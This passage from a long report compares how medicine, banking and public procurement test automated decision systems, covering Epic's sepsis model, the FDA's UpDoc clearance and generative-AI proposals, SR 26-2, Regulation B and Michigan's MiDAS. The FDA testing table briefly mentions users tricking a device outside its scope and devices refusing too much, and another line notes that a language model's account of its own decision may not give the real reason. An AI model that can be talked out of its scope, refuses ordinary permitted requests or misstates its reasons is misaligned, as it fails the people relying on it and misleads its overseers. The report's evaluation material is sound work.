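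The study covered one hospital system, and Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before they switch the model on. The objection is fair about the threshold, but in making it Epic also admitted that a hospital could not tell from the company's published figures how well the model would work there.

Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and began recommending that each hospital train it on its own patients' data before using it. In 2024, Kamran and colleagues at Michigan re-examined the original version. It did well when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay, but little better than guessing when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a common test when infection is suspected. Much of its accuracy apparently came from signs that doctors were already worried. The rent-aid assistant could look accurate for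 the same reason if a caseworker's notes in the file revealed the likely decision.

In 2022 the FDA issued guidance that treated software for time-critical alarms, such as sepsis warnings, as a medical device. In April 2024 it authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, a rival to Epic's sepsis tool, through its De Novo pathway. In January 2026 it revised the guidance on decision-support software again, and the Congressional Research Service describes its recent changes in this area as "somewhat deregulatory". Hospitals may therefore see more tools that, like Epic's, reach them without FDA review, and would have to test those tools themselves, as Michigan did.

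### What the FDA cleared when it cleared UpDoc

In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. Patients report their blood sugar by voice or text and receive instructions on how much insulin to take. UpDoc's maker calls it the first cleared device in which patients talk to a language model, so other vendors may well cite it as proof that regulators now trust language models in that role.

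The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc supports a much narrower claim. It never mentions a language model. The predicate was d-Nav, an earlier system that also guides insulin doses. Under both "Non-Clinical Performance" and "Clinical Studies", the entry is "Not applicable". The company did submit usability studies with patients and clinicians, along with software documents that included testing across expected situations. But the public summary gives no number of participants, no error rate and no effect on blood sugar. (Officially, UpDoc belongs to the same device category as calculators that predict lung function, which shows how loosely a category can fit.)

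The clearance makes sense given how UpDoc works. A clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood sugar and the rule for adjusting the dose. Separate software then computes each instruction from those settings. The company may make some changes under a plan the FDA approved in advance, but it must keep the dosing logic deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same dose. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from a consultancy that helps companies get medical software through the FDA, describes UpDoc as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol.

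Even with fixed dosing rules, errors in the conversation can cause harm. If a patient says "70" and the app records "170", the dosing software will correctly apply the clinician's rule to the wrong number, and might raise the dose of someone whose blood sugar is already low. The maximum dose limits the harm. A buyer would want to know how often such mistakes happen across accents, noisy rooms and confused patients, but the public summary gives no figure.

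Some evidence exists outside the summary. d-Nav improved blood sugar control in a randomised trial of 181 patients, published in 2019. UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, co-wrote a 2023 trial in which patients using a voice assistant for insulin reached a suitable dose faster, though it had only 32 participants. Like an employer borrowing a validity study, a hospital relying on either trial would need to check that the product tested is similar enough to the one it would use.

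It is unclear whether the FDA regards UpDoc as a generative AI device. A spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but no generative AI devices. The FDA's 2024 background paper defined a generative AI device as one in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality". Perhaps the agency decided that UpDoc's fixed dosing software produced the output that mattered. In any case, the clearance is poor evidence that a language model can be trusted to choose a dose.

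Other buyers could ask for a design that splits the work between a model and ordinary code. The rent-aid vendor could have the model extract income and household size from the documents, and have code apply the county's limits. The county could then check the extracted numbers against the documents, which is far easier than judging a whole decision.

European regulators would have classified UpDoc differently. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. It is Class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient's health, and Class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. An insulin tool would probably fall into one of the two higher classes. Products in all three classes must be assessed by a notified body, an organisation that governments authorise and manufacturers pay. A manufacturer can rely on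 clinical data from an equivalent device, but the two must have similar software algorithms, and the manufacturer needs sufficient access to the other device's data, which competitors seldom share. The EU requires a public summary of clinical performance only for Class III and implantable devices, so a European hospital may find less public information about a Class IIb product than an American hospital can find about UpDoc. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the regulation, including the rule that classifies software.

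### The FDA's 2026 ideas for generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for advice on reviewing devices that use generative AI. The agency stresses that its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is neither guidance nor a statement of what evidence companies must submit. The paper also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. Formal policy could be years away. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency's first discussion paper on AI devices came out in 2019 and the main guidance followed years later.

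FDA reviewers usually ask for tests on a representative sample of a device's inputs and outputs. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the agency as saying that, for generative AI, "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for this. The FDA is considering an approach loosely modelled on how doctors qualify, with standard tests first and observation in practice afterwards.

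#### Two measures of risk

The FDA would rate each function of a device by how independently it acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from giving information, through directing someone to act and acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. Innolitics gives several of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high risk, although both functions only give information. Among functions that act alone, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is lower risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

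The agency would judge an output by its practical effect, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive. It may also rate a function as riskier if patients use it, because they are less able than clinicians to spot mistakes. It would not consider a chatbot safe just because it sends everyone to the emergency room, since needless visits also cause harm.

These axes resemble the degrees of delegation that the county has to choose among, but they also include how serious an error would be. A company can't yet use them to work out what it has to do because, as Covington points out, the FDA has not matched regions of the grid to amounts of evidence or to Classes I to III.

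#### Ten things to test

Under the proposal, companies would begin with benchmarking, which means testing the device without patients. The FDA lists ten elements, and a company would choose among them based on the device's intended use and risk.

| Group | Element | Examples of what testers would check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger | Does it escalate emergencies in time, without false reassurance or needless alarm? |
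| Safety | Staying within its scope | Can users trick or pressure it into other tasks? Does it refuse too much? |
| Safety | Knowing its limits | Is it confident where the evidence is disputed or out of date? |
| Clinical skill | Medical knowledge | Does it apply current guidelines and notice drug interactions? |
| Clinical skill | Gathering information | Does it ask follow-up questions, or settle on a diagnosis too early? |
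| Clinical skill | Working with numbers | Does it convert units correctly and question implausible values? |
| Clinical skill | Communication | Do patients understand it? Do users trust it too readily? |
| Generalisability | Robustness | Do answers hold when testers repeat, reword or reorder the input? |
| Generalisability | Subgroups | Does it work across demographic groups, accents and reading levels? |
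| Agents only | Multi-step actions | Does it notice failed tools and ask a human before irreversible steps? |

Most of this list would apply to the rent-aid assistant with little change. An applicant should get the same answer whatever order the documents arrive in, and should not be able to talk the assistant into an approval.

The company has to test the final device, configured as people will use it. The law firm WSGR says that scores for the underlying model are unlikely to be enough. For some uses, the FDA would also evaluate the human and the AI as a team.

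Companies would set their methods and pass marks in advance, and experts independent of both the company and the model's developer would judge the answers. The FDA has not ruled out using a language model as the judge, since it would hold one to the same independence requirement.

Regulators also have to decide how well a device must perform. IDx-DR had a threshold of 85%, and a reading centre could settle who had the disease, but a worried patient's question often has no single correct answer. The FDA suggests comparing a device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or with a "median clinician in practice". Half of clinicians are worse than the median, so the second standard could be much easier to meet. The agency also asks whether a device should sometimes be compared with the care patients would get without it, which might be a long wait or nothing. In *Regulating a Moving Target*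 (2026), Lenz, an expert at a firm specialising in FDA law, objects that the agency never discusses how developers should write the requirements that are supposed to determine the pass marks. She also observes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation, the next stage, are essentially verification and validation under new names.

#### Five ways to confirm the results

Good benchmark results may not survive contact with real patients, so the FDA would add clinical confirmation. It lists five forms, in rising order of rigour and of exposure for patients:

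- **Retrospective evaluation.** The company runs the device on real inputs from past patients. This is cheap, but the device cannot ask those patients a follow-up question.
- **Shadow deployment.** The device runs on live cases, and its outputs stay hidden from the people giving care. Testers learn how it copes with current patients and messy records, but not how clinicians would react to its advice.
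- **Standardised patient interactions.** Trained actors play patients, as they do in medical school exams. Testers can repeat rare emergencies safely, though actors may describe symptoms more clearly than sick people do.
- **Clinician adjudication.** Clinicians judge the device's outputs on real cases. Much depends on how far they agree with one another.
- **Prospective study.** Researchers follow new patients under a plan set in advance, sometimes with random assignment. Of the five, only this one can directly show whether using the device improves care.

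The FDA does not think every device needs a prospective study. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency wants advice on how companies should choose among the five options and justify their choice.

#### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after

The most important question may be whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The agency describes three kinds of monitoring. Companies could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after major changes, independent clinicians could review samples of real conversations, and statistical checks could test for declining performance.

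Innolitics argues strongly for the trade. It says that a study before launch tests one version on one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. The firm sells this kind of work and had asked the FDA for such a trade in 2024, but its argument has some merit. If a device makes a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000, a study of 500 patients would miss the problem about 60% of the time. Among 100,000 users, the device would make about 100 such mistakes, which monitoring could detect.

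Those 100 mistakes would also happen to 100 real patients, and somebody would have to notice them. If clinicians reviewed a random 1,000 of the 100,000 cases, they would expect to find only one mistake. Monitoring can therefore miss most mistakes unless reviewers sample heavily or know where to look. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working, but that in her experience "that's not always happening". Lenz notes that the FDA has previously offered to accept later data in place of earlier evidence, but has been reluctant to do so in practice.

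### What hospitals and companies told the FDA

The comment period closed on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* reported more than 500 submissions. A similar split had appeared after the FDA's advisers met in November 2024. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that AdvaMed, which lobbies for device makers, thought the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its review routes.

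The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but asks for objective criteria and worked examples because two companies could otherwise rate the same product differently. It worries that sharp category boundaries would lead companies to design products to fit a category rather than to address the risk. It also opposes treating every patient-facing function as riskier. For instance, an app that collects questions for a patient's next appointment poses less risk than one that tells the patient to change a dose today.

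For buyers, the Chamber's most useful objection is to the word "competency". The Chamber wants companies to test specific tasks under the intended conditions of use, and to report where the system is reliable and where it isn't. A device that passes a broad medical exam could still be bad at the task a hospital bought it for. Broad tests are also useful, because patients will ask a chatbot things its maker never planned for, but a buyer should want results for its own task first.

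Groups representing hospitals and doctors focused on who should answer for mistakes. They argue that developers should be responsible for safety and performance because developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). ATA Action, a telehealth group, also asked for manufacturers to be held accountable and for test programmes run jointly by federal and state authorities (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*).

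This is nearly the opposite of hiring law, which holds the employer responsible whatever the test's publisher promised. The hospitals have a good case, since few of them could repeat the IDx-DR trial. But a developer cannot see how a hospital's staff use its product or how that hospital's patients differ from those in the study. Epic's model had respectable figures, but it performed worse when Michigan checked it on its own patients.

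## How banks validate the models that decide on credit

A credit model estimates the chance that an applicant will default, which lenders often define as falling at least 90 days behind on payments within a year or two. The lender can wait, count the defaults and compare them with the predictions. Banks routinely record which borrowers repaid, so they already have much of the information they need for this check, whereas the Michigan researchers needed a special study to find out how well Epic's sepsis alarm worked.

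Credit is the easiest of the four fields to check because a large lender makes many thousands of similar decisions a year and can see whether borrowers repaid without relying on a supervisor's opinion or a panel of experts. The lender also has its own reason to want accurate predictions, since it loses money when borrowers default.

That reason has limits. Bad loans show up in the lender's accounts, but no record identifies the reliable applicants it refused by mistake. The lender misses some profit, while the applicant may lose a house. Lenders that sell their loans to investors also pass on much of the loss from the bad ones.

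### What validators look at

The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, publish joint guidance on how banks should check their models. The three federal regulators replaced the old version on 17 April 2026. Bankers usually call the new one, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), SR 26-2.

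The regulators define a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into "quantitative estimates". They want banks to put the most effort into models that affect a lot of business or serve an important purpose. A bank should normally validate a model before first using it. If it urgently needs the model sooner, it should warn users about the limitations and consider restricting the model's use. Validation has three parts:

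- **Conceptual soundness.** Validators examine the model's design, assumptions and data, and the developer's own tests. They might ask whether a model built on salaried borrowers in boom years can score self-employed people in a downturn. For some models, the regulators accept that comparison with other models may be more practical than a review of the theory.
- **Outcomes analysis.** Validators compare the model's outputs with what later happened. When they do this with past predictions, they call it back-testing.
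- **Ongoing monitoring.** The bank keeps checking whether the model performs as expected while its products, customers and markets change.

How well validation works depends on who does it. The regulators want **effective challenge**, meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. They need enough expertise to find the flaws, enough independence to report them, and enough standing in the bank that managers act on their findings. An analyst whose boss has already promised a launch date may have the expertise but lack the independence and standing.

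The county from the rent-aid example probably employs nobody who could do this job. It could hire an outside expert, but the expert wouldn't be independent if the vendor chose and paid them. Even a good expert would achieve little if the county had already signed the contract and its managers could ignore the report.

Banks also buy models from vendors, who often keep the code, data or methods secret. The Federal Reserve and its partners say the same principles apply to these models. The bank, or someone it hires, should learn what it can about the model's design, development data and results, and check that the model stays accurate and fit for purpose.

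Secrecy hinders the first part of validation much more than the second. To back-test a model, a bank needs only the model's predictions, the dates it made them, and the outcomes. The bank could send a vendor last year's applications with the repayment records removed, then compare the scores with whether the borrowers repaid. It should first make sure that the vendor did not train the model on those borrowers. The county could test a secret rent-aid assistant the same way if it had reliable correct answers for comparison.

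### Ranking and calibration

Lenders can use a back-test to check two things about a credit model. The first is whether riskier borrowers get higher risk scores. Lenders often measure this with the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a random defaulter has a higher risk score than a random borrower who repaid. Many prefer the Gini coefficient, which is 2 × AUC − 1, so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect ranking scores 1. An AUC of 0.75 is a Gini of 0.5. Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63 at Michigan, which would be a Gini of only 0.26.

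The second question is whether the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 2% of the borrowers to whom it gives a 2% chance of default do default, and likewise for its other predictions. A model can rank borrowers well and still be badly calibrated. If a programmer doubled every prediction by mistake, the order of the borrowers and the AUC would stay the same, but every probability would be wrong. Conversely, if 2% of all borrowers default, a model that predicts 2% for everybody is calibrated but can't tell one applicant from another.

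Lenders need calibrated risk estimates to set a cutoff for approving loans. Suppose a lender earns $600 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses $5,000 on each default. It breaks even when the chance of default is 600/5,600, or about 10.7%. If an applicant's true risk is 8%, the lender can expect to make about $150 on the loan. But if the model estimates the risk at 16%, the lender will expect to lose about $300 and will refuse the loan, even if the model ranks applicants perfectly.

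### Thirty defaults instead of twenty

Lenders often sort loans into grades by predicted risk. Suppose one grade holds 1,000 loans, each with a predicted 2% chance of default within a year. The lender expects 20 defaults but counts 30 a year later, and then needs to determine whether the model underestimated the risk.

If each borrower's default were independent of the others', the number of defaults would follow a binomial distribution with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4. A correct model would then produce 30 or more defaults only about one time in fifty. That looks like fairly strong evidence against the model. (A lender with 20 such grades should still expect a result this bad in at least one of them about a third of the time.)

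But defaults are not independent. A recession or the closure of a large factory can push many borrowers into trouble in the same year. Suppose the economy is good in three years out of four, when 1.5% of these borrowers default, and bad in the fourth, when 3.5% do. The long-run average is exactly 2%, as the model predicted. The lender will almost never see 30 defaults in a good year, but in a bad year it expects 35 and will see at least 30 about 83% of the time. So even if the long-run prediction is correct, the lender will see 30 or more defaults about one year in five, which makes such a year weak evidence against the model.

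Adding more loans doesn't solve this problem. With 100,000 loans, the lender would expect 2,000 defaults and get about 3,500 in a bad year. A test that assumed loans default independently would put that result more than 30 standard deviations from the prediction, even though the prediction was right over the long run. The lender needs more years of data, and ten years would contain only two or three bad ones. It also has to decide whether the 2% was meant as a long-run average or as a forecast for that particular year, because as a forecast it was too low.

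An AI tool's mistakes can cluster in the same way. If a large landlord changed its lease template, the rent-aid assistant might misread several hundred applications in one month. A test on 1,000 applications from the previous month would not reveal this problem, and the usual confidence interval would be too narrow.

### The applicants who never got a loan

Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans and the lender approves 7,000. It will learn whether those 7,000 repay, but not whether the other 3,000 would have. The back-test therefore covers only applicants the lender approved.

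Lenders use several methods, known as reject inference, to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid. The cheapest is to extrapolate from approved borrowers with low scores. But those borrowers may be unusual. For example, a loan officer may have overridden the model because they had savings it did not count, in which case they would repay more often than refused applicants with the same score.

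A lender can also look up how refused applicants handled loans from other lenders. This leaves out applicants whom the other lenders also refused, and a borrower who defaulted on another lender's loan might have repaid it at a lower interest rate.

The most informative method is to approve some of these applicants at random. Suppose the lender lends to 200 people it would normally refuse, each with a predicted default risk of 15%. If the model is right, 30 will default and, at the profits and losses above, the lender will lose about $48,000. If only 16 default, the lender will make about $30,000 and learn that it has probably been refusing profitable customers, unless the economy did unusually well that year. The experiment can be expensive, and it leaves some borrowers with debts they can't pay. The 2026 guidance does not call for banks to run one.

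The county has a similar blind spot. Auditors may catch payments to ineligible households, but the county will learn that the assistant denied an eligible household only if that household appeals. The county can fix this more cheaply than a lender can. A household's eligibility is already settled on the day it applies, so the county could have experts decide a random sample of denied applications again.

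### What changed from the 2011 guidance

SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, which had shaped how US banks check their models since April 2011. The consultancy Management Solutions and the technology company IBM have both compared the two. The main differences are:

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Which banks | No size threshold | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| What counts as a model | Broad definition with no express exclusion for spreadsheets or fixed rules | Excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical or economic theory behind it |
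| How often to review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Bought-in models | Detailed advice on choosing, validating and monitoring them | Same principles, much less detail |
| Generative AI | No mention | Out of scope |

The regulators also wrote in the new guidance that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They had already adopted a general rule in 2021 that examiners would not criticise banks merely for departing from guidance. But banks had long treated SR 11-7 almost as law, and the new text makes it harder for an examiner to treat guidance that way.

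The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is worded slightly differently and says that non-compliance "alone" will not draw criticism. The accounting firm KPMG explains that regulators can still criticize a bank if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. The consultancy CRA (2026) expects the lighter rules to mean more work for some banks, which will have to measure how much business depends on each model and defend their decisions about which models matter.

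Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators in October to scrap recent policies that lighten supervision by making it harder to criticise banks.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied SR 26-2, also rescinded several older documents, including 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. A vendor's claim that supervised banks use its product is now probably weaker evidence of reliability than it was in 2025.

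### The fair-lending standard for scoring systems

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and some other characteristics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applies the Act through Regulation B, which defines an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" credit-scoring system. The CFPB sets four conditions:

- The system draws on data that compare creditworthy and non-creditworthy people who applied within a reasonable preceding period.
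- Its purpose is to evaluate creditworthiness in the lender's legitimate business interests.
- Its developers built and validated it with accepted statistical methods.
- The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it to keep its predictive ability.

A lender has to meet Regulation B's standard for credit scoring systems only if its system uses an applicant's age to predict risk. Even a system that meets the standard may not count being 62 or older against an applicant. BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B* explains that a lender may lawfully automate its decisions with a system that doesn't meet the standard. Regulation B then classes the system as "judgmental", even if no human judgement is involved.

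The standard does contain a good idea for buyers. A lender may start with someone else's scoring system, but must validate it on its own borrowers once it has enough of them. If the system fails, it no longer counts as statistically sound for that lender, even if it works well elsewhere. Hiring law, by contrast, lets an employer rely on someone else's study without ever running its own. The county could write a similar condition into its contract, accepting the vendor's evidence at first but keeping the assistant only if it passes a test on the county's own applications.

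In April 2026 the CFPB changed another part of Regulation B, removing the "effects test" and declaring that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The change took effect on 21 July (GAO, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, 2026). Under the old test, a lender whose model had a disparate impact might have had to show a legitimate business need for it. Evidence that the model predicted default would have helped. Under the CFPB's new reading, the Act does not give lenders this reason to collect that evidence.

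The law firm Greenberg Traurig writes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders to keep doing disparate-impact analysis, because they can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. The bureau left the four conditions in place, and the legal database Lexaris still showed them in September 2026.

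### Reasons for refusal

A lender that refuses an application must either explain why or tell the applicant how to get an explanation. Regulation B, as quoted by JD Supra, requires the reasons to "be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)". A lender cannot simply say that the applicant's score was too low.

A lender that uses a points system can work out the reasons for a denial mechanically. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests comparing the applicant with people who barely passed and finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest behind. Suppose people who barely passed average 40 points for payment history, 30 for income and 20 for time at their address. An applicant who scores 10, 25 and 15 is 30 points behind on payment history and 5 behind on each of the others, so the principal reason is payment history.

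A complex model may have no points to compare. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault's summary, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) says lenders must still give specific reasons when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify any. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) tells lenders not to rely on the checklist of reasons in the bureau's sample form if it does not contain the real reason.

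The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The duty remains because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. The official commentary, which the Federal Reserve reprints, applies the Act and the regulation to "all methods of credit evaluation", so a lender that uses AI must still comply. But the lender no longer has current guidance from the bureau on how the duty applies to complex models. The National Consumer Law Center, in NCLC (2025), explained to consumer lawyers how they could still use the withdrawn documents in court.

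These notices can catch some mistakes that back-tests miss. If a notice gives missed payments as the reason and the applicant has never missed one, the applicant can find the error in the credit file and challenge it. The lender would not have found the error by counting defaults, because it never made the loan. This works only if the stated reason is the real one, and a language model's explanation of its own decision may not give the real reason.

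### Why language models fall outside the guidance

In a footnote to SR 26-2, the regulators call generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and exclude both from the guidance. Other machine-learning models remain in scope. Suppose a bank uses a language model to read applicants' payslips and passes their income to an ordinary scoring model. The guidance covers the scoring model but not the language model. Still, the regulators list the quality of a model's inputs among the factors that make it risky, so a careful validator would probably test the language model anyway. If the language model made the whole decision, the bank would have to rely on its general risk-management practices alone, which the regulators say should guide it.

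People in banking disagree about what the exclusion means. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* presents it as a gap that bankers must fill themselves. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the technology is changing too fast for any fixed framework, and that existing duties and other regulations still apply. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Philadelphia Federal Reserve, similarly argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

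The second reading fits the footnote better, because the regulators did not say that banks could leave these systems unchecked. But SR 26-2 does not specify how much evidence a bank would need to justify letting a language model refuse loans.

In April the regulators promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future", but they had apparently not done so by early December. Meanwhile, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations. In September regulators proposed new guidance on managing the risks of outside suppliers, and the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) announced in November that the public would have longer to respond.

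On 4 November the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners evaluate AI in banks, including AI that makes credit decisions. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) The OCC suggests judging a system by the consequences of a failure, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it. By these criteria, a simple rule-based program that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

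Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that examiners may consider the older validation principles useful, but banks may need to adapt them to systems whose answers vary or whose suppliers keep updating them. Monitoring may have to cover rare, harmful failures as well as average performance. The law firm also stresses that the framework sets no requirements for banks, so a bank can't cite it as a standard its models have passed.

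State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group published its own AI examination questions and risk tiers in September, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). Pape reported the same month, in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026), that state attorneys general want Congress to control agentic AI more closely, the opposite of what the federal regulators did.

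The UK took a different approach from SR 26-2. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its model risk principles as SS1/23 in 2023. They took effect in May 2024 and apply to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The PRA's definition of a model covers qualitative as well as numerical outputs and has no exception for generative AI, so a language model that rates loan applications as "strong" or "weak" can count as a model. The PRA would then expect the bank to have it independently validated and to make a named senior manager responsible for the bank's model risk framework.

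A British bank has a clearer duty to produce evidence than an American one, but SS1/23 has no special test for language models. The bank's validators would have to work out how to assess the conceptual soundness of a system with billions of parameters, probably built by a company that won't show them the training data.

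## How public procurement tests and contracts for decision systems

When a public agency buys a decision system, it writes down what the system must do, invites vendors to compete, and tests what the winner delivers before accepting it. If the system fails, the agency can use remedies in the contract, such as withholding payment, making the vendor fix the fault, or ending the contract. Because the agency sets the standard the system must meet, a badly written requirement can make these tests and remedies ineffective.

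Suppose the county requires the rent-aid assistant to decide 97% of 1,000 test applications correctly, and 600 of the applications come from eligible households. The assistant can make 30 mistakes and still pass. If all 30 are wrong denials, it turns away 5% of eligible households, the same share as the staff do now. The county could instead limit each kind of error, allowing at most 12 wrong denials and 20 wrong approvals. An assistant that reached both limits would be only 96.8% accurate, but it would wrongly deny 2% of eligible households instead of 5%.

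A buyer loses much of its leverage when it accepts a product. Under the standard federal inspection clause for supplies, acceptance is generally final except for fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud, latent defects (faults that a reasonable inspection would not have revealed), and any other exceptions in the contract. County contracts follow state law, but if a county never tested for wrong denials, the vendor could similarly argue that they were not latent defects because an ordinary test would have found them.

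The county can protect itself by accepting the system in stages. It could withhold 30% of the price until experts have re-decided a sample of denials from the first six months, and it could keep the right to return all cases to its staff at any time.

### Michigan's fraud-detection system

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost about $47 million. It replaced an ageing mainframe and was used, among other things, to look for fraudulent benefit claims. For nearly two years the agency let it issue many fraud findings with no human involvement.

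*Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court decision, summarises the claimants' account of how this worked. MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with their employers' records, and sometimes spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks, including the weeks on benefits. The agency then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked. If the person didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS could record fraud by default. The agency could demand the benefits back, plus interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

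The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. Robert Charette reported the results in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018:

| How the agency made the finding | Findings | Share that were wrong | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,000 |
| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 10,000 |

An earlier review of 22,427 fully automated findings put the share at 93%, the figure people usually quote. Human involvement may have prevented some mistakes, but staff might also have handled different kinds of cases, so the table can't show how much their involvement helped.

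These percentages cover only the people the agency accused. A vendor could have made the same mistakes look much less serious by reporting them as a share of all claims. If an agency handled a million claims and made 34,000 false accusations and no other errors, its system would be 96.6% accurate. MiDAS could also have passed every part of an acceptance test that checked whether it matched records, sent questionnaires and issued findings on time.

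The agency could have exposed the problem with a very small test, by asking investigators to decide 20 flagged cases independently before it sent any notices. At the error rate in the state's review, about 17 of the 20 people flagged would have been innocent. But the agency had little financial reason to check, because false accusations brought in penalty money.

The remedies also came late. The agency refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that claimants could sue the state for damages for violations of their constitutional rights. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year, and a judge gave final approval in early 2024, about a decade after MiDAS went live. By then some of the people accused had lost homes or gone bankrupt. A contract remedy would not have helped them directly, because a vendor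 refunds the agency that bought the system.

### The federal rules on using and buying AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, tells federal agencies how they may use and buy AI. In April 2025 it replaced the Biden administration's two main memos, though it kept many of their safeguards. The current memos don't bind states or counties, but a county could copy the useful parts.

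#### M-25-21: testing before use

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. Its strictest rules are for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for a significant decision. OMB presumes that a system that decides who gets federal benefits is high-impact. The agency has to:

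- test the system before using it, in a way that reflects expected real-world results
- write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects, and compares its benefits with existing agency processes
- have the assessment reviewed by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system, and get a signature from the official who accepts the risk
- monitor the system, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight
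- give people timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- let users and the public send feedback, where appropriate.

Agencies can test a system even when the vendor keeps its model secret, so secrecy doesn't excuse them from testing. They can send the system questions and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results back. The second method requires the agency to trust that the vendor ran the test honestly.

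OMB sets no maximum error rate. An agency could find that its system wrongly denies 10% of eligible people, record this in the assessment, and have an official sign it. The signature identifies who accepted the risk, which may make officials more careful, but it doesn't show that the risk is low.

Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. That officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system, after finding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must tell OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and renew the waiver each year.

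#### M-25-22: testing before purchase

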